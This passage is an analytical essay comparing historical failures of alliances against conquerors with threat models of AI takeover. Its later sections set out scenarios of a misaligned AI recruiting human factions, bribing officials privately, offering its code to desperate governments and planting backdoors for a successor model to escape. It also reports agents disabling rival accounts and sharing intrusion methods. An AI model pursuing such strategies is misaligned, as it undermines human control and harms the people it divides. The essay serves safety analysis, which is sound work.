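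The four soon fell out over Poland and Saxony. In January 1815 Britain and Austria signed a secret alliance with defeated France against Russia and Prussia. Napoleon escaped from exile at the end of February and reached Paris in March. He found a copy of the treaty there and sent it to the tsar, hoping to break up the coalition. The treaty gave the tsar a good reason to leave, but he stayed in the alliance, and the allies beat Napoleon at Waterloo in June.

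### Testing the conditions

These alliances suggest four things that might have saved the ones that failed. Each was also present in at least one failure.

| Condition | An alliance it helped | A failure in spite of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A single leader | The Greeks under Sparta | The alliance that beat Qin in 247 BCE, until a rumour removed its general |
| A ban on separate peace | The allies of 1814 | Prussia in 1795 |
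| Subsidies | The allies of 1814 | Prussia again |
| Betrayal or harm by the encroacher | Athens in 479 BCE, the Pueblos, the allies of 1814 | Chu, which attacked Qin alone |

Leadership seems to work only when the other members of an alliance don't fear the leader. Thucydides mentions that Sparta took no tribute from its allies, whereas the Montauks had been giving the Narragansetts presents for years by the time Miantonomi of the Narragansetts called the Montauks brothers. Athens had the stronger claim to command at sea in 480 BC, but its strength gave the smaller cities a reason to refuse its command. A leader may have to be strong enough to be useful and still look content with what it has.

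A ban on separate peace is only a promise, like the Belgae's promise to help each other against Caesar. Such a promise is more reliable if breaking it brings an immediate penalty, as it did in 1814, when an ally that deserted would have lost its monthly payment while three large armies were close by.

Subsidies can prevent free-riding and outbid the encroacher, but they don't reduce distrust. If the Mexica did offer Tlaxcala a share of their empire in 1520, Tlaxcala's kings presumably turned it down because they didn't believe the offer. Smaller monthly payments might have tempted them more.

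Betrayal did more than anything else to make people recognise the threat, but they were betrayed at different times. Miantonomi turned against the English after they pointed pikes at him, and by then Uncas was benefiting greatly from them. The European powers were cheated one after another over about fifteen years. They could survive this because each was large enough to lose a war and recover, whereas a Chinese state that Qin had beaten was usually left smaller.

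The Greeks also started by settling their wars with each other, the condition most obviously missing elsewhere. Nobody arranged a peace between Tlaxcala and the Mexica before Cortés came, or between Samori and Tiéba. With so few successes to compare, it is hard to know whether reconciliation made the Greek league possible or whether only cities already willing to reconcile came to the meeting.

### Local allies, weapons and disease

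All this assumes that the losers lost because they were divided. They might have lost anyway.

The case for blaming disunity starts with the weakness of the early conquerors. William Thompson, who with Jack Levy counted European alliances, argued in *The Military Superiority Thesis and the Ascendancy of Western Eurasia in the World System* (1999) that historians had given European arms too much credit, and that local allies and the weaknesses of the states under attack mattered more. The political scientist J. C. Sharman went further in *Empires of the Weak* (2019), arguing that before the late eighteenth century Europeans had no general military advantage over the large states of Asia and Africa. They sent tiny expeditions, held ports and sea lanes, and deferred to rulers such as the Mughal emperors of India, whom they could not have beaten on land.

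Hassig thinks that in Mexico, Tlaxcala alone would have defeated Cortés in 1519 if it had kept fighting. In Peru, the Inca ruler Manco besieged fewer than 200 Spaniards in Cuzco in 1536 with an enormous army. The Spaniards survived with the help of Andean allies, whose number grew from under 1,000 to over 4,000 and included two of Manco's brothers.

But the conquest of Peru had begun with a victory in which allies played almost no part. In November 1532 Francisco Pizarro and 168 men seized the emperor Atahualpa in the town square of Cajamarca, in front of thousands of his followers. They had surprise, horses, steel swords and a few guns. Steel and horses largely explain how they captured him, though not how so few men went on to hold Peru.

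Disease is harder to weigh because it also caused disunity. An epidemic, probably of smallpox, is thought to have killed the previous Inca emperor and his heir a few years before Pizarro arrived, and two of the emperor's other sons then fought a civil war over the throne. In Tenochtitlan, smallpox killed Moctezuma's successor after about eighty days. It killed Tlaxcalans too, so it gave the Spaniards' allies no advantage over the Mexica. It did help the Spaniards, most of whom had survived it as children, and over the following century it killed most of the people who might have driven them out. In tropical Africa, disease instead kept Europeans near the coast for centuries.

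Whether unity would have been enough therefore depends on the date. Sharman's argument covers roughly 1500 to 1800, and it doesn't hold for the late nineteenth century. At Omdurman in 1898, about 50,000 soldiers of the Mahdist state in Sudan, under one ruler and with one plan, attacked a British and Egyptian army half that size. Around 10,000 of the Mahdist soldiers died, compared with 48 on the other side, because the British had machine guns, modern artillery and magazine rifles.

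Distance can also protect people from a stronger enemy when unity alone is not enough. The Caledonians united against Agricola and lost, yet the Romans gave up most of his conquests in the far north within a few years. Kaufman and colleagues report that the sea between Asia and Europe was an important barrier to Persia, which must have helped a league of 31 cities look stronger than it was.

If the peoples of central Mexico had united in 1519 and killed every Spaniard, others would have come from Cuba, probably bringing smallpox. The Pueblos won a victory that complete, and the Spaniards were back in twelve years. Unity would have given the Mexican peoples time, but how much this helped would have depended on whether they could get horses and guns before the next expedition landed.

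### No ruler to capture

The most united societies in the Americas tended to fall sooner than less united ones, which suggests that unity did not protect them. The Mexica lost their capital two years after Cortés reached it. The Spaniards took the Inca capital one year after Cajamarca, though an Inca court survived in the mountains until 1572.

The Mapuche of southern Chile had no king or capital. They lived in small kin communities, each with its own headman, and chose war leaders when they needed them. In 1553 they killed the Spanish governor Pedro de Valdivia in a campaign led by Lautaro, who had learned how to deal with horses while working in Valdivia's stables. In 1598 they killed another governor, Martín García Óñez de Loyola, who as a young officer had captured the last Inca ruler. By 1604 they had destroyed or emptied every mainland Spanish town south of the Biobío River. Spain accepted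 the river as a border in 1641, and the Mapuche stayed independent until Chile conquered them between 1861 and 1883.

The Maya also had many rulers. Spanish expeditions began invading Yucatán in 1527 but took about twenty years to control the north, and they never held much of the interior. The last Maya kingdom, on an island in Lake Petén Itzá, fell in 1697.

Atahualpa's capture shows the danger of depending on a single ruler. His people were used to obeying him, so when he ordered them from his cell to collect a ransom of gold and silver and leave the Spaniards alone, they mostly did so for eight months. The Mapuche had no single ruler, so nobody could give them all such an order or surrender on everyone's behalf. After the Spaniards killed Lautaro in 1557 and the war leader Caupolicán the next year, the Mapuche chose new leaders.

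Suppose a country has twenty valleys. An invader can subdue two of them a year, and each subdued valley has a one-in-five chance of throwing him out each year. Once he holds ten valleys, he loses two a year and gains two, so on average he never holds more than half the country. If the valleys all obey one king, the invader can take the whole country with a single victory if he can force that king to order them to submit.

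A kingdom is also worth more to a conqueror than a society without a central government. Kaufman and colleagues point out that an empire grows more easily when it can turn what it conquers into further power. In Mexico and Peru the Spaniards took over existing tribute lists and labour drafts. The Mapuche had neither, so the Spaniards would have had to build a government from nothing in every valley while under attack.

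The difference has other explanations. Southern Chile was remote and wet and had no great silver mines, so Spain had less reason to persist. The Mapuche also had decades to learn, and by 1600 they were excellent cavalry. Having many rulers also did not protect the highland Maya of Guatemala. The K'iche' and the Kaqchikel were enemies, both had sent envoys to the Spaniards, and in 1524 the Kaqchikel helped Pedro de Alvarado defeat the K'iche'.

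Having many rulers instead of one seems to give an encroacher more people to recruit but fewer who can surrender the whole country. This protects best against a small force that wants to govern through a local ruler. It protects much less against settlers, who want the land without its people and don't need a ruler's agreement to take it. The peoples of New England had no emperor to capture, and settlers still took their land. The Mapuche had no single ruler either, but when Chile wanted their land for farms and had the railways and modern rifles to take it, they lost within about twenty years.

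People can also fight for a common purpose without a ruler. Mapuche communities joined forces for a campaign and then went home. Po'pay's towns also joined forces, using a knotted cord to coordinate, but their alliance broke up when he tried to become something like a king.

### A king for the Māori

Some Māori drew the opposite lesson and decided that they needed a king. In 1840, when Britain annexed New Zealand, about 2,000 Europeans lived there. By 1858 there were 59,000, slightly more than the number of Māori, and they wanted farms. One chief after another was selling land that his neighbours also claimed, and many of these sales were meant to settle a grievance or get ahead of a rival. Each sale brought settlers closer to the neighbouring tribes.

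Several chiefs thought the British were strong because they had one queen. In 1858, after years of meetings, some tribes chose Pōtatau Te Wherowhero, an old and famous war leader from Waikato, as the first Māori king. Those who joined placed their land under his protection and agreed not to sell it without his consent. This countered the selective offer, because a buyer could no longer get land by winning over a single chief.

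The unity was only partial. The movement was strongest in the middle of the North Island. Most Ngāpuhi in the far north stayed out. In the 1820s, the Ngāpuhi chief Hongi Hika had used muskets to slaughter Waikato people. Te Arawa, around Rotorua, also had old enemies among the king's supporters and sided with the government.

The movement survived the death of its first leader, Pōtatau, in 1860, and his son Tāwhiao succeeded him. In July 1863 the governor, George Grey, sent an army into Waikato. It grew to more than 12,000 men, many of them professional soldiers, while the king's side probably never had more than about 2,000 in one place. The king's men were also farmers, and a tribe had to send them home to plant or go hungry. In April 1864 several hundred warriors from the east coast set out to reinforce the king, but Te Arawa fought them and turned them back.

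Those few hundred would not have beaten 12,000 soldiers. A rising by every tribe might have, or it might have made the war expensive enough for London, which was already complaining about the cost, to stop it. By 1863, though, settlers outnumbered all Māori combined, and even a united Māori force would have had to fight the British Empire as well. The odds would have been far better in 1840, but the tribes had only just stopped fighting each other, and 2,000 Europeans did not seem threatening enough to make them choose a common king.

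Tāwhiao withdrew into the hills to the south, where his people kept Europeans out for nearly twenty years. The government confiscated about 1.2 million acres of Waikato, including land whose owners had taken no part in the war.

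## Would an advanced AI find people as easy to divide?

So far every encroacher has been human. Some researchers worry that a future one will be a misaligned AI, an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. They fear an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive power over humanity against its will. The Mexica lost to Cortés despite vastly outnumbering him, so humanity's billions of people, its armies and its control of the power switch might not be enough to prevent a takeover.

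### Three conquerors as precedents

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) built an argument on this comparison. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the research group AI Impacts, was answering people who thought that an AI could take over only if it had more power than the rest of the world combined. Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque all began with far less than that. In 1506 Afonso helped the Portuguese king plan to seize the main ports around the Indian Ocean, and by 1513 he had carried out the plan, usually with about a thousand European soldiers.

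Kokotajlo's argument has five premises:

1. A force with a tiny share of a region's people and wealth can sometimes conquer it. Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan had.
2. The force needs better technology and diplomacy than its opponents, but not vastly better. In several battles Afonso's enemies had more cannons than he did.
3. It can start out knowing very little. Cortés had heard only rumours of a rich empire.
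4. It can quarrel with itself. Cortés had to defeat the Spaniards who came to arrest him, Pizarro's side fought a civil war in the middle of the conquest, and Afonso took Malacca against a rival's orders.
5. It wins largely through local allies, whom it gains by exploiting local conflicts.

If these are right, an AI would not have to outmatch humanity. Kokotajlo suggests imagining humans fighting "humans-with-AI-advisers" rather than robots. In this scenario, the side with the advisers wins, and the advisers somehow end up as the real rulers, using the people who obey them to put down the people who don't. The AI might not need new weapons, because better software for drones, hacking and propaganda could be enough. He adds that he is not a historian, and that his cases are suggestive but prove nothing about AI.

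Kokotajlo argues that technology alone did not decide the conquest. He imagines Cortés giving all his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them and leaving. He doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, so he credits the conquerors with unusual cunning, learned from earlier conquests. But if those 500 had been Tlaxcalans, backed by a large army that needed only a way to break the enemy's line, they might well have beaten the Mexica. According to Hassig, Tlaxcala's rulers were steering Cortés about as much as he was steering them.

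Kokotajlo replies that if the conquerors had no special cunning, his conclusion becomes stronger, since an AI would need less of it too. That is true, but Tlaxcala joined Cortés because it feared the Mexica, so an AI's chances might depend less on how clever it is than on how much people already fear one another.

### Disease, selection and the historians

Several readers, including Matthew Barnett, objected that Kokotajlo had underrated disease. Kokotajlo added a caveat that small forces can do this "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", then withdrew it after reading three history books. He points out that disease did not help Afonso. He also argued that even if epidemics destroyed nine-tenths of the strength of the Mexica and the Incas, the Spaniards were still hugely outnumbered. His critics replied that a society that loses nine-tenths of its people also loses its chain of command,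 so its strength falls by much more than that.

In Mexico, Cortés made his crucial alliance with Tlaxcala in 1519, before smallpox arrived, so disease can't explain how he found allies. But the later epidemics helped Spain keep control.

Kokotajlo also anticipated the objection that he had cherry-picked his cases. He argues that three such conquerors coming from one small peninsula within a few decades can't be a coincidence, and that he did not choose two wins from a long list of failures, because the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. He predicted that a third such conqueror must exist, went looking for one, and first heard of Afonso on the morning he wrote the essay.

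This was a fair test of whether such successes were common, but it could not reveal failures. Kokotajlo claims only that small forces *occasionally* win, so the Spaniards' long failures against the Mapuche and the last Maya kingdom don't refute him. But they do matter for estimating how likely a small force is to win.

Historians would be more likely to dispute what the three men achieved. In Sharman's view of Europeans in Asia, Afonso won a foothold rather than an empire, and Kokotajlo acknowledges that Afonso wanted only the ports. Cortés had reinforcements from other Spanish expeditions. An AI could get reinforcements by copying itself, but each copy would need computers to run on.

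### An offer to the desperate

An AI that lacked computers might ask a government for them, as Lukas Gloor imagined in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In his scenario, the AI sends copies of its code, with detailed engineering instructions, to foreign governments, preferably ones with "little to lose and a lot to gain", and promises them world domination in return for their help. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote this scenario in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* when explaining why people might be unable to shut down an AI much cleverer than they are. Such an AI might also hack critical systems to gain bargaining leverage, or talk people into leaving it switched on.

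Gloor's AI makes a selective offer, best suited to someone like Arung Palakka, who had already lost his country when he approached the Dutch. The offer would also put pressure on governments that were not desperate. If one country might accept, its neighbours would face the same kind of choice as the New Zealand tribes that had to decide whether to buy muskets. Each might accept for fear of being the only one without what the AI offered.

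This argument has the same weakness that Lawrence raised about colonial conquests, where the most willing collaborators had the least to give. A government with little to lose probably has few data centres and engineers. It might still give an AI somewhere to hide, which could be very useful to the AI. No government has reported receiving such an offer from an AI, so this scenario remains hypothetical.

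### An encroacher that its victims build

Rival companies and states are building AI themselves, which gives them a power over it that the peoples of Mexico never had over Spain. They own the data centres, supply the electricity and chips, and pay the staff who keep it running. A misaligned AI would stop running if they all cut it off at the same moment.

Cortés depended on his hosts too, above all when he fled to Tlaxcala in 1520. That did not save Mexico, because he needed only one host, so every possible host would have had to refuse him. The more suppliers who must refuse in order to stop an encroaching power, the less its dependence on them protects people.

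Suppose copies of an AI could run in any of ten countries, and each country is 90 per cent likely to shut them down. If the countries decide independently, the chance that all ten do so is only 35 per cent. Now suppose the AI needs new chips, and making them requires the cooperation of ten firms. If each firm independently has a 50 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is more than 99 per cent. Chip supply does have such bottlenecks, since a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, as Rendall and colleagues note. People seem to have much more control over chips that have not yet been made than over those already installed around the world.

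An advanced AI would also be harder to recognize as an outsider than the Spaniards were for the Tlaxcalans, because companies would already be using it as a product or a worker. Each company or state would tend to see its own AI as a tool and its rival's as the threat, a tendency that the race between states encourages.

### Talking to everyone at once

Po'pay's runners took days to carry a message that a government can now send in seconds. Faster communication should reduce distrust, as messages did in Cason and Mui's experiments, but it should do less to reduce free-riding.

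People also know the history. A minister who has read about Qin's offer of 600 *li* of land to Chu should at least be suspicious of a similar offer. Kokotajlo thinks the peoples of Mexico and Peru lost partly because they had never met conquerors like the Spanish, while the Spanish had practice at conquest. Japan in the 1850s is a more hopeful example. Its rulers faced Western powers with far better weapons, but they knew what had just happened to China, and Japan kept its independence.

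But an AI would have learned the same history, because companies train AI on what people have written. A minister who understands how encroachers behave may still not know whether a particular AI is one. He may be like the bystander in Che and colleagues' model, who stays out because she doubts she is next. If AI harmed only some groups at first, a possibility Park and Tegmark have modelled, everyone else would have the same doubt.

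An AI's clearest advantage over older encroachers would be its ability to bargain privately with millions of people at once. Qin had to send an envoy to each court, but an AI could make a different offer to every official, engineer and soldier it talked to, in that person's own language, and remember all the answers. Secret offers can also cost an encroacher far less than open ones, as in the earlier example of three polities.

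An advanced AI would have trouble keeping its offers secret. Conversations with an AI usually leave a record on a server, and anyone who receives an offer can copy it and send it to a newspaper. The AI would also have to get past the company running it before it could bribe anyone else. Most people are not pivotal members of any group. The engineers who can cut the power to a data centre, and the ministers who can order them to, would be worth far more to an AI than a million ordinary users.

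### What an AI's promise is worth

The people an advanced AI approached would have to decide whether to believe it. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher in Hong Kong, expects that to be difficult in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* He starts from a standard model in which two sides want shares of the same pot. War destroys part of the pot, so some peaceful division is always better for both. They fight anyway if they disagree about who would win, or if one of them can't trust the other to keep the bargain.

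Both problems look worse with an AI. It is hard to measure what AI systems can do, and people and AIs have never fought a war that either could learn from. Trust is a problem because the AI's power is growing.

Suppose people and an AI divide a pot of 100 this year and another 100 next year. A war this year would destroy a fifth of both pots, and the winner would take the remaining 160. The AI has a 10 per cent chance of winning now, so people can expect 144 on average if they fight. If they wait, the AI's chance rises to 80 per cent, and a war next year would leave 80 for the winner.

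Even if the AI gives people the whole pot this year, it won't accept less than 64 next year, because it can expect that much by fighting. People would then get 36 next year and 136 over the two years, which is less than the 144 they expect from attacking now. Both sides would do better than war with a bargain that gave the AI 30 over the two years and people 170. They can't reach it because nobody will believe that the AI would settle for 30 once it could get 64. This is a commitment problem, like the fear that an ally will turn on its partners after victory.

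A human faction that helped an AI would face the same problem. The Dutch kept rewarding Arung Palakka because they still needed his soldiers, but a faction can't count on staying useful to an AI that gets better every year. Goldstein adds that human enemies often restrain their wars by keeping to recognised limits, such as a border or a ban on bombing cities. An AI may have no territory, cities or civilians, so the two sides would have fewer such limits to agree on. The old ways of securing a promise, such as exchanging hostages or arranging marriages between families, would not work either.

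All this should make careful factions hard to recruit. But not every faction is careful: Tlaxcala's kings fought for three cities that they never got. An AI could also pay in advance, with money or useful software, so that the faction wouldn't have to trust it to pay later. The AI would then have the reverse of Qin's problem, because it would have to trust the faction not to take the payment and do nothing.

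Goldstein limits his argument to AIs of roughly human-level power. A far stronger AI might not bargain, since it would lose almost nothing by fighting.

### Could people divide the AIs?

The conquistadors fought among themselves a great deal, yet they divided the local peoples rather than being divided by them. Kokotajlo's explanation is that they were presumably united in the ways that mattered, and he expects AIs to be good at coordinating too. If he is wrong about AIs, people could use divide and rule against them, for example by rewarding one AI for exposing another.

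In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines what it would take for AIs with different goals to cooperate. He imagines a model, GPT-6, that could hide a back door in some code to let a later model, GPT-8, escape human control. GPT-6 has different goals from GPT-8 but hopes that GPT-8 will share its power afterwards. However, GPT-8 may not exist yet, and once it has escaped it could keep all the power.

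The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested two ways round this. One AI might write a promise into its own code, where the other could check it. Carlsmith objects that with today's kind of AI, the first would need to be able to rewrite its own neural network, the second would need to be able to read it, and both would probably have to hide the method from people. Or GPT-6 might predict GPT-8's behaviour so accurately that GPT-8 would return its help, because GPT-8 would understand that GPT-6 had helped only because it foresaw this. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky assumes too quickly that these things are possible. He also doubts that AIs only somewhat more capable than humans would obviously unite against people, who would still hold most of the power.

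Carlsmith worries more that AIs would not need a deal. Companies train their models on similar data in similar ways, so GPT-6 and GPT-8 might want much the same things, or at least have more in common with each other than with any human. That would leave people few differences to exploit. He allows that different training could also push AIs apart, perhaps further than people are used to seeing among themselves.

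Experiments show that AI agents often cooperate badly, though the agents were doing office work rather than planning a takeover. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied users who had to share something scarce, such as a computing budget. They compared teams in which each user had a separate agent with a single agent that served everybody.

| Shared task and model | One agent for everyone | Separate agents that could talk |
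| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing budget, Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| Computing budget, Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Code changes before a deadline, Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Code changes before a deadline, Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Urgent clinic appointments, Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
| Urgent clinic appointments, Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |

The percentages in the first four rows show how much value the agents achieved compared with the best possible plan. Those in the last two show how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who made way for them got a new one. Larger teams did worse at sharing the budget, partly because many agents never did anything. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, the share of agents that did anything fell from 82 per cent in teams of four to 25 per cent in teams of sixteen. Some models also killed or shrank other agents' jobs without consent, about four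 to seven times per run, though Opus 5 never did.

*When AI Agents Clash* describes an experiment from *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Researchers put three Claude agents on one software project with incompatible instructions and did not tell them about each other. Without any bribe, the agents assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and escalated until they were disabling rival accounts.

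Even copies of one model with a common goal can do worse as a team than a single copy working alone. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, had one manager agent and eight programmer agents, all running on the same Claude model, build a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 a patient, but no program could do both. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model they tested, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent's program did. On another task, building a news recommender, the safety gap between the same model's team and a single agent was only 3 points.

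The sepsis teams tested their finished program less often than single agents did, noticed harm less often and were less likely to try to fix it. Those three differences statistically account for 84 per cent of the gap. Each agent kept to its own part and left the patients' safety to the others, which looks much like free-riding, although no agent gained by it.

The remedies were simple, which is bad news for anyone hoping to keep AIs divided. Srinivasan and colleagues brought the sepsis teams back to the single agent's standard by making one agent responsible for safety and having the manager write a shared safety document. Paliskara and colleagues gave the clinic agents better instructions, and Opus 5's success rate rose from 71 to 95 per cent, well above the single agent's. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment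 in which nine agents shared a resource on which they could complete eight jobs. Only one of 24 groups using Google's Gemini completed every job when all nine agents received the same number, compared with 13 groups when each agent received a different number, presumably because the agents no longer all made the same choice.

AIs that wanted to cooperate against people could presumably appoint a leader or hand out numbers too. In one 2026 incident, OpenAI agents used a message board to share ways of breaking into systems, which helped them carry out an attack. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others, whereas people from Pecos informed on the Pueblo rebels.

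Nobody in the hospital or office experiments offered an agent a reward for informing on the others, so the results are little evidence of whether AIs would do it. People could make such an offer, since they still control the computers and the money. But they could also retrain or delete the informer afterwards, so an AI that understood this would distrust their promises for the same reason they have to distrust an AI's.

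### How persuasive is AI already?

An AI that wanted human allies would have to persuade them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this skill in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most cases, a participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something neutral.

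The researchers tried hard to find humans who could win. The elite debaters included four world champions, chose the issues by vote and did about eight hours of paid research. The best could earn a £1,000 bonus. Many of the debaters then came back for coaching, where they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
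| --- | --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI was also better at getting people to act. Compared with people who had talked about something else, those who had talked to one of 18 professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more.

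The AI seems to have won by writing more. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. People changed their views more in conversations that contained more checkable claims, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Limiting how fast an AI can write to officials might therefore be a sensible precaution, though it would also make the AI less useful.

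Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on the people who answered again had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An AI would have to keep talking to people to hold their support.

The participants were paid to discuss policies with a stranger, and most had little to lose by changing their minds, whereas a minister deciding whether to desert an alliance has advisers, time to think and rivals eager to expose him. But the AI would only need to persuade the ministers whose decisions could break the alliance. People who want to hold an alliance together could use the same AI, if the companies that control it let them.

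No one has yet seen an AI use these skills to split people for its own ends, and researchers disagree about whether one would try. Carlsmith estimated a chance of about 25 per cent that an advanced AI trained with standard methods would behave well in training partly to gain power later. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. These figures are judgements rather than measurements, and power-seeking AI might not work through human factions at all.

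### People who would choose the AI

Some people might accept rule by an AI without being persuaded. Rendall and colleagues cite the philosopher Morgan Luck, who argues that domination by a friendly super-AI "might not be so bad". The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has suggested that a superintelligent AI might pursue the values people would hold if they were impartial and perfectly rational. Rendall and colleagues reply that philosophers dispute whether intelligence leads to moral insight, and that an AI might recognise the right values without acting on them.

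Other people might side with AIs out of sympathy. Goldstein thinks that AIs might rebel if societies kept them as slaves, and some humans might consider such a rebellion just. Still others might reason, as Plenty Coups did about the Americans, that the newcomers will win anyway and it is better to be on good terms with them. None of these people would regard the AIs as the enemy, so it would be odd to say that they had failed to unite against them.

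The Dutch judges in Henley's account of northern Sulawesi are perhaps the closest precedent. Neighbours who distrust each other's courts and governments might hand their quarrels to an AI because it is an outsider with no relatives to favour. For some years they might get fairer judgements than before, but they might later be unable to dismiss the AI, as the chiefs of Minahasa found with the Dutch.

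## What does a formal model of divided resistance to AI predict?

People could also lose power to AI without any AI rebelling, if companies used it to replace them at work. Workers who are no longer needed can't strike effectively, and over time they might lose their political influence as well as their wages. Park and Tegmark (2023) built a mathematical model in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* to explain why people facing this prospect have not united against it.

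The encroacher in their model is a group of people and companies, not an AI. This "AI replacement movement" wants to deploy AI without restrictions. A "pro-human movement" opposes it and wants to limit AI to uses that help workers instead of replacing them. Some of the pro-human side are current victims, such as illustrators who lost work to image generators. The rest are future victims, whose jobs AI can't do yet. Future victims can make some sacrifice to help the current ones now, or they can wait and see. In 2022 many artists waited, because AI art still had obvious faults. A year later it was good enough to take away much of their income.

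### A chain of battles

The pro-human movement has a total strength *F*, divided equally among *m* parts. If *m* is 1, it is completely united. The replacement movement is *s* times as strong overall, with a total strength *sF* divided equally among *n* parts. Strength includes money, people, public support and morale.

One part from each side fights at a time, and each side's chance of winning is proportional to the strength of its part. A pro-human part has strength *F*/*m* and its opponent has *sF*/*n*, so the pro-human side wins a battle with probability

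*p* = 1 / (1 + *sm*/*n*)

The war then works like a game between two gamblers. The pro-human movement starts with *m* coins and the replacement movement with *n*. The loser of each battle hands over one coin, and the game ends when one side has them all. The pro-human movement's chance of winning the whole war is

*q* = (1 − (*sm*/*n*)ᵐ) / (1 − (*sm*/*n*)ᵐ⁺ⁿ)

If *sm* equals *n*, each battle is even and *q* is *m*/(*m* + *n*).

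A movement that splits into more parts can therefore survive more defeats, but each part is weaker and loses more often. The table gives the pro-human movement's chance of winning when its opponent has ten parts.

| Pro-human parts (*m*) | Opponent half as strong (*s* = 0.5) | Twice as strong (*s* = 2) | Four times as strong (*s* = 4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 99.0% | 84.0% | 38.7% |
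| 3 | 99.7% | 78.5% | 7.5% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 33.3% | 0.1% |

A united movement wins 71 per cent of its battles against the strong opponent, while a movement in five parts wins only a third. Against the weak opponent, the united movement wins 95 per cent of its battles, but losing the first would end the war. The divided movement wins 80 per cent, but it can survive some defeats.

Park and Tegmark prove that if *s* is large enough, complete unity gives the movement its best chance of success, and that this chance falls steadily towards zero as the movement splits further. With ten opposing parts, unity beats a split into two only if *s* is above about 2.5. They assume that the real value of *s* is high enough, because AI companies have a lot of money and their AI systems keep improving. That is plausible, but strength in the formal model also includes public support, and nobody has measured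 the total.

### When a member refuses to unite

Uniting costs each member *c* at the start. If the movement wins, the member gains *b* in every later year. She cares less about later years than about the present, at a discount rate *r*, so all those years together are worth *b*/(eʳ − 1) to her now. If the movement has *m*₀ parts and could merge into a smaller number, *m*₁, she refuses when

(*b*/*c*) × (*q*(*m*₁) − *q*(*m*₀)) / (eʳ − 1) < 1

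In words, she refuses if the improvement in the odds, multiplied by what victory is worth to her, is less than the cost.

Suppose the movement has two parts and faces an opponent that has ten parts and is four times as strong. Uniting raises the movement's chance of winning by about 21 percentage points. Suppose also that victory is worth 10 a year to a member, and that she values each year about 9 per cent less than the one before. Victory is then worth 100 to her in total and uniting is worth 21, so she agrees to unite if it means giving up 10.

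Park and Tegmark name five attitudes that could make her refuse. The numbers below are invented to fit this example.

| Attitude | What changes | What uniting seems worth, if it costs 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Myopia | She counts each year half as much as the one before | 2 |
| Naivety | She thinks victory would bring her only 4 a year | 9 |
| Collaborationism | She thinks victory would cost her 10 a year, because she expects to gain from replacement | −21 |
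| Defeatism | She thinks the opponent is 20 times as strong | 0.05 |
| Complacency | She thinks the opponent is half as strong | −4 |

Several of these attitudes have appeared before. Plenty Coups was a defeatist in this sense, because he expected the Americans to win whatever the Crow did, though he may well have been right. Arung Palakka would count as a collaborationist. The naive member resembles the bystander in Che and colleagues' model, who doubts that the attacker will come for her.

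Defeatism and complacency are opposite mistakes about *s*, but both lead members to refuse to unite. Uniting is worthwhile only if it might change the result. Defeatists think the movement will lose even if it unites, while complacent members think it will win anyway.

| Strength the member believes the opponent has (*s*) | Chance of winning in two parts | Chance if united | Gain from uniting (points) |
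| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 99.0% | 95.0% | −4.0 |
| 2 | 84.0% | 80.0% | −4.0 |
| 4 | 38.7% | 60.0% | 21.3 |
| 6 | 5.6% | 40.1% | 34.6 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.1% | 9.0 |
| 20 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1 |

In this example she gives up the 10 only if she believes that *s* is between about 3.3 and 9.8. A little exaggeration therefore helps the movement, because someone who thinks the opponent is six times as strong is keener to unite than someone who correctly thinks it is four times as strong. But too much exaggeration backfires. A campaigner who convinces people that nobody can stop the AI companies may harm the movement as much as a company spokesman who convinces them that there is no threat.

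### A vote that rules out free-riding

Park and Tegmark assume that the movement unites only if every member agrees. This rules out free-riding in their model, because a member who refuses blocks the merger and so can't benefit from other people's unity.

Suppose the movement has three parts, its opponent is again four times as strong, victory is worth 100 to each part, and each part now loses 25 by uniting. A merger of all three raises the chance of winning from 7.5 to 60 per cent. That increase is worth about 52 to each part, more than the 25 it loses, so all three vote for the merger under the unanimity rule.

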